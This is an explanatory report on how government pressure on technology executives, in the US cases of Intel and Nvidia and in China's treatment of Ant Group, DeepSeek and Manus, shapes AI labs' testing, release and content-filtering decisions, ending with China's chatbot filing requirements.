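# How state pressure on technology executives affects the safety choices of frontier AI labs

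## State leverage over technology executives and what counts as a safety choice

State leverage over technology executives is a government's power to change what a company does by putting pressure on the company or the people who run it. It matters for artificial intelligence because a handful of companies, the frontier labs, develop the most capable general AI models, and a few executives at each lab decide how thoroughly to test a model and when to release it to the public. Officials with leverage over those executives can therefore influence these decisions. Only actual cases can show whether this makes the labs more careful, less careful or neither.

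By mid-2026, such pressure had become a normal part of releasing a model in the United States. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both got the government's go-ahead before widely releasing their newest models. This came about through a mix of export-control threats, licensing requirements and talks with agencies that sometimes disagreed with each other.

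### Formal and informal leverage

Formal leverage is pressure through a legal power, such as a licence, an order, a fine, an approval or a prosecution. Informal leverage is pressure without a binding legal act, such as a summons to a meeting, a public threat, a private request or a promised favour. Americans call much of this informal pressure jawboning, meaning that officials press a private company to do something they have not ordered or could not lawfully order. Leverage can target either the company or the person who runs it.

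| | On the company | On the person |
|---|---|---|
| **Formal** | Licences, export controls, fines, approvals of share sales, government contracts, access to a market | Arrest, prosecution, travel bans, orders that remove someone from a post |
| **Informal** | Public threats, hints about future contracts, private requests, promised favours | Summonses to a minister's office, public calls to resign, help in keeping or regaining a post |

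Two of the US government's formal levers are little known. A supply chain risk designation is a finding that a supplier endangers government systems, and it can bar the supplier from defence work. In an "is-informed" letter, the Commerce Department tells a particular company that it needs an export licence. Officials can use either against a single firm without new legislation.

A statute is public, and a company can promptly challenge it in court. Informal pressure, by contrast, tends to happen in emails, phone calls and closed rooms, as Calvert (2026) points out in an essay on government censorship. According to a Cato Institute paper on jawboning, which is mainly about social media, informal pressure on the right middlemen can accomplish nearly anything legislation can, and many things it cannot.

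In practice officials mix the two, usually by hinting at a formal power they have not used. *Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning* (Lakier, 2026) gives an example. In 1971 the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses American broadcasters, issued a notice suggesting that stations playing songs in praise of drugs might lose their licences. A few weeks later it circulated a list of 22 songs. The commission did nothing else, but stations across the country dropped the songs. Some went well beyond the request and dropped everything by certain artists, whatever the lyrics.

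Sometimes a government has leverage but hardly any formal power. When the White House intervened in 2026 over the release of Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, it had no specific authority to block a release, and Anthropic could in theory have ignored the request. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* attributes the leverage to the threat of making an already poor relationship worse.

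Informal channels can also carry influence from the industry to the state. In May 2026 President Trump was about to sign an order setting up a voluntary review of new AI models. The White House called off the signing about three hours beforehand, after David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, phoned him with objections that some in the industry shared. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) argues that the cancellation left the labs worse off than the order would have, because the government now gets access to their models through back channels, case by case and without stable rules.

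Pressure on an executive works differently from pressure on a company. Shareholders bear the loss from a fine, and the company can appeal, borrow or wait. An executive who faces arrest or dismissal bears that loss alone and may be willing to give up something that belongs to the company to avoid it. A chief executive's job was at stake in two recent American cases, both at chipmakers rather than frontier labs.

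### Intel in 2025 and Nvidia in 2026

On 6 August 2025 Senator Tom Cotton sent an open letter to Intel's board, asking about chief executive Lip-Bu Tan's connections to Chinese semiconductor firms allegedly linked to the country's government and military. The next morning Trump posted that Tan was "highly CONFLICTED and must resign, immediately". Intel's shares fell about 4% before the market opened, according to Semafor's *Trump calls on Intel CEO to resign over China ties* (2025).

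Trump and Tan had never met, and Intel scrambled for an appointment. Reuters' *Intel CEO sought help from Nadella and Huang before meeting Trump* cites two people familiar with the talks who said Tan asked the heads of Microsoft and Nvidia to vouch for him. Trump and Tan met on 11 August for roughly 40 minutes. The headline of Woodhouse (2025), *Trump says Intel CEO has 'amazing story,' sets Cabinet talks*, conveys the immediate change in Trump's tone. On 22 August Intel announced that the government would take 9.9% of the company for $8.9 billion. Of that, $5.7 billion came from grants that Washington had awarded but not yet paid, and $3.2 billion came from a defence chip programme. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters.

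Trump described this as a trade. GBH (2025) quotes him as saying of Tan, "He walked in wanting to keep his job". According to Fortune (2025), Trump recalled telling Tan that Intel should hand over 10% of itself, and said that Intel agreed. But an Intel spokesperson told Reuters that Tan needed no persuading to engage with the administration. Two Reuters sources said Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had been talking about an equity stake for weeks, and Lutnick said Tan had told him at an earlier meeting that he did not want the grants as a handout. Tan never resigned, though Trump had demanded it. Trump's attack very probably led to the meeting, but it is less clear that it led to the stake.

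President Trump wanted Nvidia, which dominates the market for the chips that train and run AI models, to keep its chief executive. Jensen Huang resigned from the post on 12 November 2026 after news reports of extramarital affairs, one of them with a woman whom US officials suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence. On 17 November the board still said it did not intend to take him back. Trump publicly urged it to do so, and administration officials spent a weekend working out a strategy and offering the company assurances, according to CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO* (2026). The board voted unanimously to reinstate him on 23 November.

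NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026) reports that Trump told CNBC, "I convinced them," referring to the board. The board said its conversations with Huang had satisfied it about his candour and ability to lead, and that input from senior government officials had left it confident his return posed no national security risk. Trump also said the board had been much easier to persuade once the share price had dropped, which suggests another explanation for its decision, though he didn't seem to intend it as one.

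The one change Nvidia made that month that sounds like a safety measure concerned trade compliance. It set up a National Security and Export Control Committee and, as Orton (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*, began looking for a chief compliance officer. These steps affect where chips may go, not how anyone tests or releases a model. Intel's agreement, as the company published it, does not address AI safety. No evidence shows that either episode changed a safety measure. Nor has anyone shown that Huang gave the administration anything in return for its help, though a chief executive reinstated with a president's backing has an obvious reason to stay on good terms with the administration.

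### What a frontier lab decides

A safety measure here means a step that reduces harm from a model. Frontier labs decide whether to take such steps when they choose what to test, when to release a model, which requests to block, which uses to forbid and who may inspect it.

In pre-release evaluation, the lab or an outside body tests whether a model can do something dangerous before the public can use it. They compare the result with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the lab has promised stronger protection. A model reaches one of Anthropic's thresholds if it could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches its "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risk, and at "Critical" it requires safeguards during development. Holding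 back a finished model is therefore also a safety measure, and probably the most expensive one.

After releasing a model, a lab can run a safety classifier alongside it, a separate AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests or answers. A lab can also write usage restrictions into its contracts, which ban customers from certain uses, such as some kinds of military work. It can also let outsiders test its models, and several American labs have agreed to pre-release testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department.

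METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) gives a baseline for what counts as a safety choice. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the published safety policies of twelve companies as of December 2025. All twelve described safeguards on deployed models and some form of oversight. Nine set conditions for stopping a deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. Seven committed to drawing out a model's full abilities during tests. A test that fails to do this can make a dangerous model look harmless.

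Most of these promises began as voluntary commitments, with no legal penalty for breaking them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of weaknesses in AI governance, objects that the labs define what safety means, judge whether they have met their own standard, and interpret the results. Executives therefore have considerable discretion over safety, and a government can pressure them over how they use it.

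### Safety measures and content control

Governments also want things from AI companies that have little to do with preventing harm. One is content control, meaning limits on politically unwelcome output, such as criticism of a ruling party or opinions that a minister dislikes. Content control can use the same tools as safety measures. A classifier that blocks instructions for making a nerve agent can, with different training, block questions about a massacre, and a government that requires a cyberattack test before release can just as easily require a test of political loyalty.

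The worry also arises in the United States. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that critics of the White House's plans for safety evaluations fear a licensing regime that would refuse release to models with "woke" output, or that officials would use to extract unrelated favours. The Strategist's *‘AI safety’ needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse* (2025) objects that the industry's usual meaning of AI safety covers a chatbot that encourages self-harm but leaves out protection from abuse by governments. Its example is the Chinese Communist Party's use of generative AI for repression.

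If a lab adds filters after a visit from officials, they count as a safety improvement only to the extent that they stop harm. Where they stop dissent, the state has gained control over content, and counting that as safety would make coercion look better than it is. Some filters do both, and their two effects should be counted separately.

### Two expectations about pressure

Threats could plausibly make companies safer. A firm that expects regulation has a reason to take precautions first, either to prevent the law or to shape it. It also knows its own product better than officials do, so it can find a workable precaution faster than an agency can write a rule. *Agency Threats* (Wu, 2011) defends regulatory threats on roughly these grounds. Wu thinks they are hard to justify in settled industries but useful where the technology is new and the facts are unclear and changing, which describes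 frontier AI fairly well. His essay discusses when agencies should make threats and does not measure whether firms behaved better afterwards. Scholars have studied that question in other industries, but their results apply to AI only by analogy.

Brito (2014), replying to Wu, was unpersuaded. He noted that agencies often use informal methods to avoid the reviews and other checks that slow formal rulemaking. Without those checks, an agency can make threats for bad purposes as well as good ones.

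That leads to the opposite expectation, that executives who are exposed to the state will do whatever it wants. Gregory (2026), of Clemson University, argues in *From oversight to coercion* that in authoritarian regimes, safety regulations meant to restrain corporate power become tools for coercing compliance. Gregory applies the argument to the United States, citing the Trump administration's declaration in March 2026 that Anthropic, a company that had promoted itself on safety, was a supply chain risk. On this view, a stronger threat moves a company further in whichever direction the official wants.

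When a government asks for more testing, firms might comply because they fear future regulation or because their executives simply serve the state. The two explanations predict different results when the state asks for something else, such as fewer restrictions, a political favour or a faster release. If threats make firms regulate themselves, some caution should survive such a request, because firms still fear future regulation. If executives simply serve the state, they should drop safety measures as soon as an official finds them inconvenient. A change of government, or of a president's mind, is also a useful test because it can change what the state asks for.

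The self-regulation argument assumes a threat tied to harm, such as "fix this or we will legislate", but the threat to Tan's job had no such condition. The obedience argument does not easily explain why some companies refuse. Lakier finds that pressure on social media companies during the COVID-19 pandemic had very mixed results, and suggests that the companies' size and power may explain this. Courts can also strengthen a company's refusal, because American law distinguishes persuasion from coercion, though the line between them is much disputed.

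### Why cause is hard to show, and five questions to ask

A lab that tightens its testing a month after a minister's threat may have been about to do so anyway. Anthropic, OpenAI and others had safety policies well before the confrontations of 2026, and they revise them as their models improve. California's Senate Bill 53 also requires large developers to write, follow and publish a safety framework, so a lab that publishes one after federal officials call may be complying with that law. Competition also affects safety standards, usually by lowering them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* observes that when one lab weakens its standards, its rivals have a market reason to follow. A lab that drops a safety measure under political pressure might therefore have dropped it anyway.

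The people involved are unreliable sources on why a decision was made, because companies are reluctant to admit that they yielded and politicians like to claim that they won. Nvidia's board and Trump gave different reasons for the same decision in the same week. The public record will also stay incomplete, because outsiders never hear about the most successful private requests.

A company may also change what it says without changing what it does. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) takes up Jonas Schuett's argument that pausing development is so costly that labs have strong incentives to comply only superficially, even with their own commitments. A new paragraph in a policy is weak evidence that a lab's practice has changed, and better evidence would be a delayed release, a blocked category of requests or an outside tester with real access.

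Five questions keep these problems in view, and they apply to any case in any country:

1. What lever did the state use?
2. What did the state ask for?
3. What did the company do, and when?
4. Would the company have done it anyway?
5. Did the change outlast the pressure?

The fourth answer depends largely on the dates in the third, because a step that a company announced before the threat cannot be a result of it. The next best evidence is what comparable companies did when nobody was pressing them. Often the answer will be "probably" or "nobody knows".

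In 1962 President Kennedy wanted the American steel companies to keep to an earlier agreement not to raise prices. He threatened them with antitrust investigations and the loss of Pentagon contracts, and they brought their prices down. They probably would not have done so on their own, since within a year all of them had raised prices again, this time for good. Lakier attributes the difference between the steel companies and the radio stations to cost. Dropping 22 songs cost a broadcaster almost nothing, while losing its licence could have ruined it. A steelmaker's whole business depended on its prices. Frontier labs face both kinds of demand. Rewording a published policy costs a lab about as little as dropping a song cost a broadcaster, while keeping a finished model off the market as competitors sell theirs is much closer to a steelmaker giving up a price increase.

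## China's suspension of the Ant Group share sale

In November 2020, Chinese financial regulators suspended the share sale of Ant Group, the company behind the payment app Alipay, two days before its shares were due to list in Shanghai and Hong Kong. The sale would have raised about $37 billion, a world record. Over the next three years, the regulators reshaped the company. The dispute was about loans, not AI models. But the regulators could point to a real risk, and they pressed both the company and the man who controlled it, so the case can help show whether such pressure reduces harm or only produces obedience.

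### From the speech to the suspension

Jack Ma co-founded the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba and controlled its affiliate, Ant. On 24 October 2020, the day after Ant and its bankers set the price of the shares, he spoke at a finance summit in Shanghai. According to a translation on the blog Interconnected, he said he had been torn about speaking. He compared the Basel Accords, the international rules on how much capital banks must hold against losses, to a club for the elderly. He accused Chinese banks of a "pawnshop mentality" because they lend against collateral. He also argued that innovation is impossible without risk, and said, "We cannot use yesterday's way to manage the future."

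Two days later, the business magazine Caixin published a critical analysis, *Jack Ma Needs a Refresher on How Financial Regulation Works* (2020). For three days from 31 October, a newspaper affiliated with the central bank ran commentaries rebutting the speech argument by argument.

On 2 November four regulators summoned Ma, executive chairman Eric Jing and chief executive Simon Hu to a joint meeting. Pandaily's *Shanghai and Hong Kong Halt Ant Group's IPO* (2020) lists the regulators as the central bank and the agencies overseeing banking and insurance, securities, and foreign exchange. Fortune (2020) reported that the regulators warned that Ant would face the same limits on capital and borrowing as banks. The same day, the central bank and the banking regulator published draft rules for companies that make small loans online.

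The Shanghai exchange suspended the listing on 3 November, two days before trading was due to start, and Hong Kong halted its part too. The Shanghai Stock Exchange's *Decision to Suspend the Listing of Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2020) cites the summons and a change in the regulatory environment, and states that these might leave Ant unable to meet the conditions for listing. Regulators had issued the summons only the day before, and they had also just contributed to the regulatory change.

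On 5 November Ant and its underwriters dropped the sale and arranged refunds. The Shanghai Stock Exchange's *Q&A on the Suspension of IPO by Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2021) describes this as a decision by the company and its underwriters, which the exchange respects and supports. Read alone, that description could suggest that Ant withdrew voluntarily.

### How Ant lent without carrying the risk

Ant found borrowers through Alipay, used its data to judge who was creditworthy, and passed on nearly all the lending. Partner banks funded many of the loans. Ant also bundled loans and sold them to investors (securitisation). By the end of June 2020 it had arranged 1.7 trillion yuan of consumer credit and 0.4 trillion yuan of credit to small businesses, according to Ant Group's 2020 prospectus. Its own lending companies held about 2% of the total.

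The more credit Ant arranged, the more its partners paid it in fees, but others bore almost all of the loss when a borrower defaulted, so Ant had a reason to lend too freely. Ant said in its defence that its partner institutions assessed every loan independently, but this did not reassure regulators. Gulf Today's *China issues rules to regulate online micro lending business* (2020) reports that Guo Wuping, the banking regulator's head of consumer protection, said companies like Ant effectively do the work of banks and should adopt similar risk controls.

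The draft rules would have required an online lender to fund at least 30% of any loan it made jointly with a bank. The table illustrates what this meant for Ant, assuming that all 1.7 trillion yuan of its consumer credit was joint lending and that Ant held 2% of those loans. The last row shows Ant's losses if 3% of the loans fail and it loses in proportion to its share.

| | At 2% | At 30% |
|---|---|---|
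| Loans Ant must fund itself | 34 billion yuan | 510 billion yuan |
| Loans others fund | 1,666 billion yuan | 1,190 billion yuan |
| Ant's loss if 3% of loans fail | about 1 billion yuan | about 15 billion yuan |

Ant would have had to find another 476 billion yuan, when its total assets were 315.8 billion, according to KrASIA's *How AI and vast data support Ant Group's financial empire*. In return, it would have owned the extra loans and earned interest on them. But the draft also limited a lender's borrowing to its own net worth through channels such as bank loans, plus four times its net worth through bonds and similar securities, according to China Justice Observer's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Online Microfinance Business* (2020). A lender that used both limits in full could fund six yuan of loans for each yuan of its own capital, so 510 billion yuan of loans would have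 needed at least 85 billion yuan of Ant's own capital.

These sums are upper limits because they rest on too strong an assumption. Gulf Today cites a central bank figure of 1.43 trillion yuan for all consumer loans that Chinese banks sourced through technology firms. That is less than Ant's consumer credit alone, which suggests that a good part of Ant's credit was securitised or funded in other ways. But even half the extra burden would have turned a company that mostly collected fees into one that carried a lot of debt and risk. Investors had been paying for the fee business, and they valued technology firms at about four times as much per yuan of profit as banks.

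The 30% requirement applied to other online lenders as well as Ant, including JD Digits, the finance arm of the online retailer JD.com. Caixin (2020) reported that JD Digits had funded only about 4% of the credit in one of its main loan products.

### Ant's restructuring and Ma's return

Ma largely disappeared from public view. On 26 December 2020 the central bank ordered Ant to "rectify" its business, accusing it of poor governance and of defying compliance requirements. Ant announced an overhaul on 15 January 2021, according to the Wikipedia article *Ant Group*. In June it set up a consumer finance company, and it owns half of that company, according to Caixin (2025).

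In April 2021 the antitrust authority fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for pressing merchants to sell only on its platform. The micro-lending rules remained a draft for the time being, but the banking regulator imposed their central requirement separately. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that, from 1 January 2022, online platforms that lend in partnership with commercial banks had to fund at least 30% of the loans.

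Ma gave up control of Ant in January 2023, when a change in its shareholding arrangements cut his voting rights from more than half to about 6%. In July the authorities fined Ant and its subsidiaries 7.12 billion yuan. By then Ant's valuation had fallen 73%, from 2.1 trillion yuan just before the planned listing to 567.1 billion, according to Wallstreetcn's *蚂蚁分拆融资启幕* (2026), a Chinese article on the group's recent fundraising.

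Ma began to reappear around 2023, occasionally visiting Alibaba's campus and posting on its internal staff forum. On 17 February 2025, President Xi Jinping held a symposium for private entrepreneurs in Beijing, and state television showed Ma in the front row. Geopolitechs' *China's President Xi Meets With Chinese Tech Business Leaders* notes that Liang Wenfeng, founder of the AI lab DeepSeek, sat in the same row. According to Xinhua's *Xi urges healthy, high-quality development of private sector* (2025), six executives spoke at the meeting, and Ma was not among them. Fortune's *Xi hosts summit with Jack Ma, Chinese private sector leaders* (2025) links officials' friendlier attitude to a slowing economy and to companies such as Alibaba aligning themselves with Xi's push for leadership in AI. Ma still seldom appears in public. DIGITIMES's *Jack Ma's rice-field message and Alibaba's new AI confidence*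 (2026) described his planting rice with Alibaba and Ant executives outside Hangzhou in 2026 as a rare appearance.

### Punishment for a speech, or overdue regulation

Many Western reports described the suspension as retaliation, including TechCentral's *Jack Ma's blunt words just cost him $35-billion* (2020). The timing supports this interpretation. In May 2020 the government's annual work report still called for a tolerant approach to internet platforms, and the securities regulator had fast-tracked Ant's listing. The listing was suspended ten days after Ma insulted the regulators. The Wall Street Journal reported that Xi had personally stopped it.

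In *Agility Over Stability* (2021), Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar then at the University of Hong Kong, sets out the other reading. She points out that the central bank was already drafting tighter capital and risk rules for financial technology companies in 2018. It issued more rules and guidelines in the summer of 2020, and even after Ant had filed to list, it signalled that it would regulate Ant as a financial holding company. Zhang suggests that Ma saw tighter regulation coming and spoke in a last attempt to lobby against it. In *China's Regulatory War on Ant*, published by Project Syndicate, she calls the outcome inevitable, whatever Ma had said.

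Zhang is convincing about the rules, because a government that only wanted to punish one man would hardly have spent two years preparing them or applied them to his competitors. The timing is harder to explain without the speech. If the regulators were protecting small investors from paying a technology company's price for something that would soon be treated as a bank, they had reason to act before the listing was approved, not two days before trading. Most likely Ant would have faced a rule of this kind in any case, and the speech determined how suddenly and publicly the regulators acted.

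### Why Chinese regulation swings

Zhang sees Ant as one instance of a recurring pattern in which China's top leaders hold great power but know little about any particular industry, so they leave the details to specialist agencies. As long as the leaders want growth, those agencies avoid tough action, and companies lobby the leadership or play one agency off against another. Censorship mutes public complaints, so the leaders learn of a problem late. They intervene once it threatens social stability, and agencies at every level turn aggressive at once, with courts too weak to restrain them. Zhang compares this to "bang-bang control" in engineering, in which a controller has only two settings, like a heater that is either off or at full power.

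Zhang gives four reasons why the government's approach changed with Ant. The leadership was nervous about financial stability after a wave of fraud among websites that matched small lenders with borrowers. State banks resented Ant for taking a large part of the interest while the banks carried the risk of default. Ant had grown by designing products that no existing rule quite covered. Finally, the central bank kept pressing for controls because it would have to rescue the banks if the loans went bad. This last reason also explains why the central bank had not been passive, which is an obvious difficulty for Zhang's theory.

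Other scholars put more weight on politics. According to a ProMarket excerpt from Zhang's book *High Wire* (2024), Barry Naughton and Jude Blanchette observe that inequality and gaps in regulation had existed for years. They think the campaign came when it did because the 2022 Communist Party congress was approaching and officials needed a chance to prove their loyalty. The easing after that congress fits their account, but the slowing economy also gave leaders a reason to relent.

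The theory also predicts how China will regulate AI. In The Strategist's interview *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*, Zhang warned that China's lax approach to AI could "sow the seeds for a regulatory crisis tomorrow". If she is right, Chinese AI developers can expect little pressure for some time and then a great deal.

### What the crackdown did to investment, innovation and speech

The campaign then spread from Ant across the Chinese internet industry. In 2021 regulators opened a surprise cybersecurity review of the ride-hailing company Didi two days after it listed in New York. Zhang writes in *High Wire* that by March 2022 Chinese technology companies had lost $2 trillion in market value from their peak about a year earlier.

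*When Platform Antitrust Chills Entrepreneurship*, by Rong, Sokol and colleagues, measures how the antitrust guidelines for internet platforms that China brought into force on 7 February 2021 affected start-ups. The data cover 168 technology-related industries from 2020 to 2022. Large platforms such as Alibaba and Tencent had been heavily involved in 41 of these before the guidelines, and the other 127 served as a comparison group. The study uses difference-in-differences, which compares the change in the first group with the change in the second, so anything that hit all the industries equally, as the pandemic might have, cancels out.

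Monthly investments in the exposed industries fell by 22.66% relative to the comparison group, and the number of new firms fell by 17.37%. Most of the decline in investment was in early-stage funding. Founders who did start companies tended to avoid business models like those of the big platforms. The decline is surprising because weakening the big platforms should leave more room for newcomers. Rong and colleagues attribute the result to uncertainty about what regulators would object to next.

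The study cannot separate the effect of the guidelines from that of the rest of the crackdown, which hit some of the same industries in the same months. This matters little for judging the pressure's overall effect. A bigger problem is that some of the money may have moved into the comparison industries, in which case the gap overstates the total loss. One sign of this is that the think tank MacroPolo (2024) found a shift towards advanced manufacturing among China's top 40 venture capital funds, while investment in education, financial technology and gaming had nearly stopped.

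Fortune (2024) repeated more dramatic but less trustworthy data from the research firm IT Juzi, in which the number of companies founded in China fell from 51,302 in 2018 to 1,202 in 2023. The firm's chief executive said the data did not cover all start-ups. The number also peaked two years before the crackdown, so the crackdown cannot account for the whole fall.

Investors seem to fear the discretion of Chinese officials in particular. *Impact of Antitrust Regulations on Firm Market Value* (2025), an event study, found that share prices reacted more strongly to announcements of Chinese antitrust legislation than to announcements of American or European laws.

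The effect on innovation is less clear. Zhang told The Strategist that the crackdown had few if any good results, though it let the state steer investment towards "hard tech". Whether that was a loss depends on what the money would otherwise have produced. State-backed funds also took stakes in key subsidiaries of the technology companies, which gave the government more say over content moderation but did nothing about risky lending.

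Executives' willingness to speak is harder still to measure. China's most outspoken businessman went quiet for years, and other executives almost certainly noticed. Founders and investors who described the start-up market to the Financial Times in 2024 did so anonymously, though people in many countries would ask for anonymity before criticizing their own industry. Zhang adds that technology executives gave large sums to charities and social projects to ward off further political pressure.

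### What Ant can and cannot show about AI labs

Ant is poor evidence that the threat of regulation makes companies careful. It had faced the central bank's drafts since 2018, but in mid-2020 it still held only 2% of the loans it arranged. That year it changed its name from Ant Financial to Ant Group, which Zhang's paper describes as an attempt to avoid regulatory scrutiny. Ant changed how it lent only under direct orders and a binding rule.

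A regulator can check a lender's accounts to see whether it funds 30% of its loans. No comparable number shows whether a lab has tested a model properly, so the same pressure on an AI developer might produce impressive paperwork without better testing. American labs can also go to court, whereas Ant had no realistic way to fight the decision. Ant was unusually exposed because it needed official approval for a sale two days away. A lab with no such approval pending would have more room to refuse the government's demands.

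Executives' silence may be more relevant to AI than the lending rule is. If Zhang is right that Chinese leaders act late because they hear about problems late, frightening executives out of arguing in public makes the delay worse. The people who know most about an AI model's dangers usually work for the company that built it. Ant now builds such models itself. Shi, writing for the Cheung Kong Graduate School of Business, reports that Ant spent 35 billion yuan on AI research and development in 2025 and has released very large open models.

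The state used mostly formal measures against Ant: the suspension, the lending rules, the central bank's orders and the fines. The summons was informal, but the exchange cited it as a legal ground for the suspension. Officials asked Ant to put its own money behind its loans and to accept supervision as a financial company. Nobody publicly told Ma to keep quiet, though someone may have done so privately.

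Ant abandoned the share sale within two days of the suspension, announced its overhaul ten weeks later and had a new consumer finance company by June 2021. It is very unlikely to have done this without pressure, since its prospectus presented the old arrangement as a strength. But the central bank had already drafted rules, so regulators would probably have forced much of the change even if Ma had not given his speech.

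The changes to Ant's lending outlasted the pressure. The 30% requirement took effect more than a year after the suspension. In August 2025, after Xi had again invited Ma to a meeting, Ant's consumer finance company was still expanding and selling its first bonds.

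## Chinese AI labs under state supervision

Regulators only had to withhold one approval to stop Ant's share sale, but AI developers in China depend on officials for much more. The state can decide whether a chatbot opens to the public, whether founders may sell their company abroad and sometimes whether an engineer may leave the country. The best-known labs are DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu (called Z.ai outside China). They release many of their models with open weights, meaning that anyone can download a model's parameters and run it on their own machines, and neither the lab nor the state can then recall it.

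### Travel limits on researchers and executives

The first reports of travel limits appeared in March 2025, a few weeks after DeepSeek's founder sat in the front row at Xi's symposium. GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel* summarises a Wall Street Journal article reporting that officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang province had warned AI researchers and executives to avoid the United States, though without formally banning travel there. The officials feared that travellers might reveal information about China's progress, or that Washington might detain them as bargaining chips.

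DeepSeek's staff faced stricter limits. Osawa and Liu's *DeepSeek, a National Treasure in China, is Now Being Closely Guarded* cites three people familiar with the company who said its executives had barred some model developers from traveling abroad freely. Two other people said that Zhejiang's government was screening investors before they could meet DeepSeek's leaders. The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* says that staff also had to hand in their passports, and that outsiders could not tell whether the company or the state had made the rule.

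The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*, which draws on Bloomberg, reports that by May 2026 other private companies were also asking top researchers to surrender their passports. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, adds that officials reportedly chose people for a restricted list based on their work's importance to the country, not just their seniority. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not respond to questions. All of this rests on anonymous sources, so the number of people affected is unknown.

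The reported motives for the limits are secrecy and national advantage, not model safety. The limits might even harm safety somewhat, because researchers who stay in China have fewer chances to compare test methods with colleagues abroad, but nobody has measured this.

### The Manus case

Manus is an AI agent, a program that browses the web and writes reports for users. Its maker builds on other companies' models, so it is not a frontier lab, but its case is the clearest example of how far the Chinese government will go to keep AI technology in China.

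Manus had offices in Beijing and Wuhan until summer 2025, when it laid off staff in China and rebranded as a Singapore firm, according to ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Meta bought the company on 29 December 2025. In March 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's top economic planning agency, summoned two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to Beijing. Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that officials questioned the pair about possible breaches of foreign investment rules, then told them they could not leave the country.

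On 27 April the NDRC ordered the parties to undo Meta's acquisition of Manus. Its one-line statement, translated by Crellin (2026) in *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*, prohibited foreign investment in Manus "in accordance with laws and regulations", without naming any. The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus* (2026) identifies the issuer as the NDRC's office for foreign investment security review, which makes national security the formal ground. The Associated Press's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) suggests that the underlying concern was the transfer of advanced technology.

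When China blocked Meta's acquisition of Manus, it was not clear how anyone could reverse a finished deal, as Gordon (2026) noted in *China’s decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal*. The reversal took more than three months. On 11 August Manus told some users that it would delete data they had created since the acquisition. According to China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026), its founders were running it again by September, but its future ownership was unsettled and there was talk of Tencent becoming the largest shareholder.

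China had limited formal power over an American buyer and a company based in Singapore, but it was holding two of the company's founders in the country. That probably gave the order much of its force, although Meta also had its own reasons to avoid a dispute, including the large revenue it earns from Chinese advertisers.

### Guidance on chips

Chinese officials also influence which chips the labs use. In the summer of 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in a chip it had designed for the Chinese market. That September the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told companies including Alibaba and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip, although no published rule required them to stop.

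Such guidance can disrupt a lab's work. The same newspaper reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on chips from Huawei, China's leading chip designer, and that technical failures delayed the model and led the company to return to Nvidia chips. A delay like this unintentionally gives a lab more time for testing.

### How a public chatbot gets approval

The state's main formal control over what a model may do is filing, which a public chatbot must complete before launch. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, set this requirement. They cover services for the public in mainland China and exempt models that a company uses only for research or internally. A provider whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of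 China (CAC). In practice, this requirement covers almost any general chatbot.

The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) tells providers what to assess. It took effect in November 2025, and DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Ant helped to draft it, along with a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The procedure works roughly as follows:

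1. The provider builds its test material. It needs a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords, a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and another 500 that it should answer.
2. It checks the training data. If more than 5% of a sample from some source is illegal or "unhealthy", the provider may not use that source. It must also filter everything it does use.
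3. It tests the model's answers in their raw form, before any outside filter has altered them.
4. It submits the assessment report and supporting material to the provincial office of the CAC. Officials can try the model themselves before the national office decides.
5. Once the service is open, the provider monitors it, suspends users who keep entering forbidden material, refreshes the keywords weekly and the questions monthly, and repeats the assessment after important updates.

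A company that only adds an already filed model to its own product usually goes through a lighter registration instead of the full assessment, which has precise pass marks.

| What the provider tests | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
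| Answers to test questions | 1,000 by hand and 1,000 by software | 90% free of every listed risk |
| Questions to refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions to answer | 300 | At most 5% refused |

### How much of the filing test concerns safety

An answer fails if it contains any of 31 listed risks. Three are plainly political: inciting subversion of the state or the socialist system, harming national security or the national image, and undermining national unity or social stability. Two more, "false and harmful information" and other illegal content, could cover almost anything an official dislikes. Another three cover terrorism, ethnic hatred, and violent or obscene material. The remaining 23 would be familiar to regulators in other countries and include nine kinds of discrimination, infringement of copyright and privacy, defamation, and bad answers in fields such as medicine.

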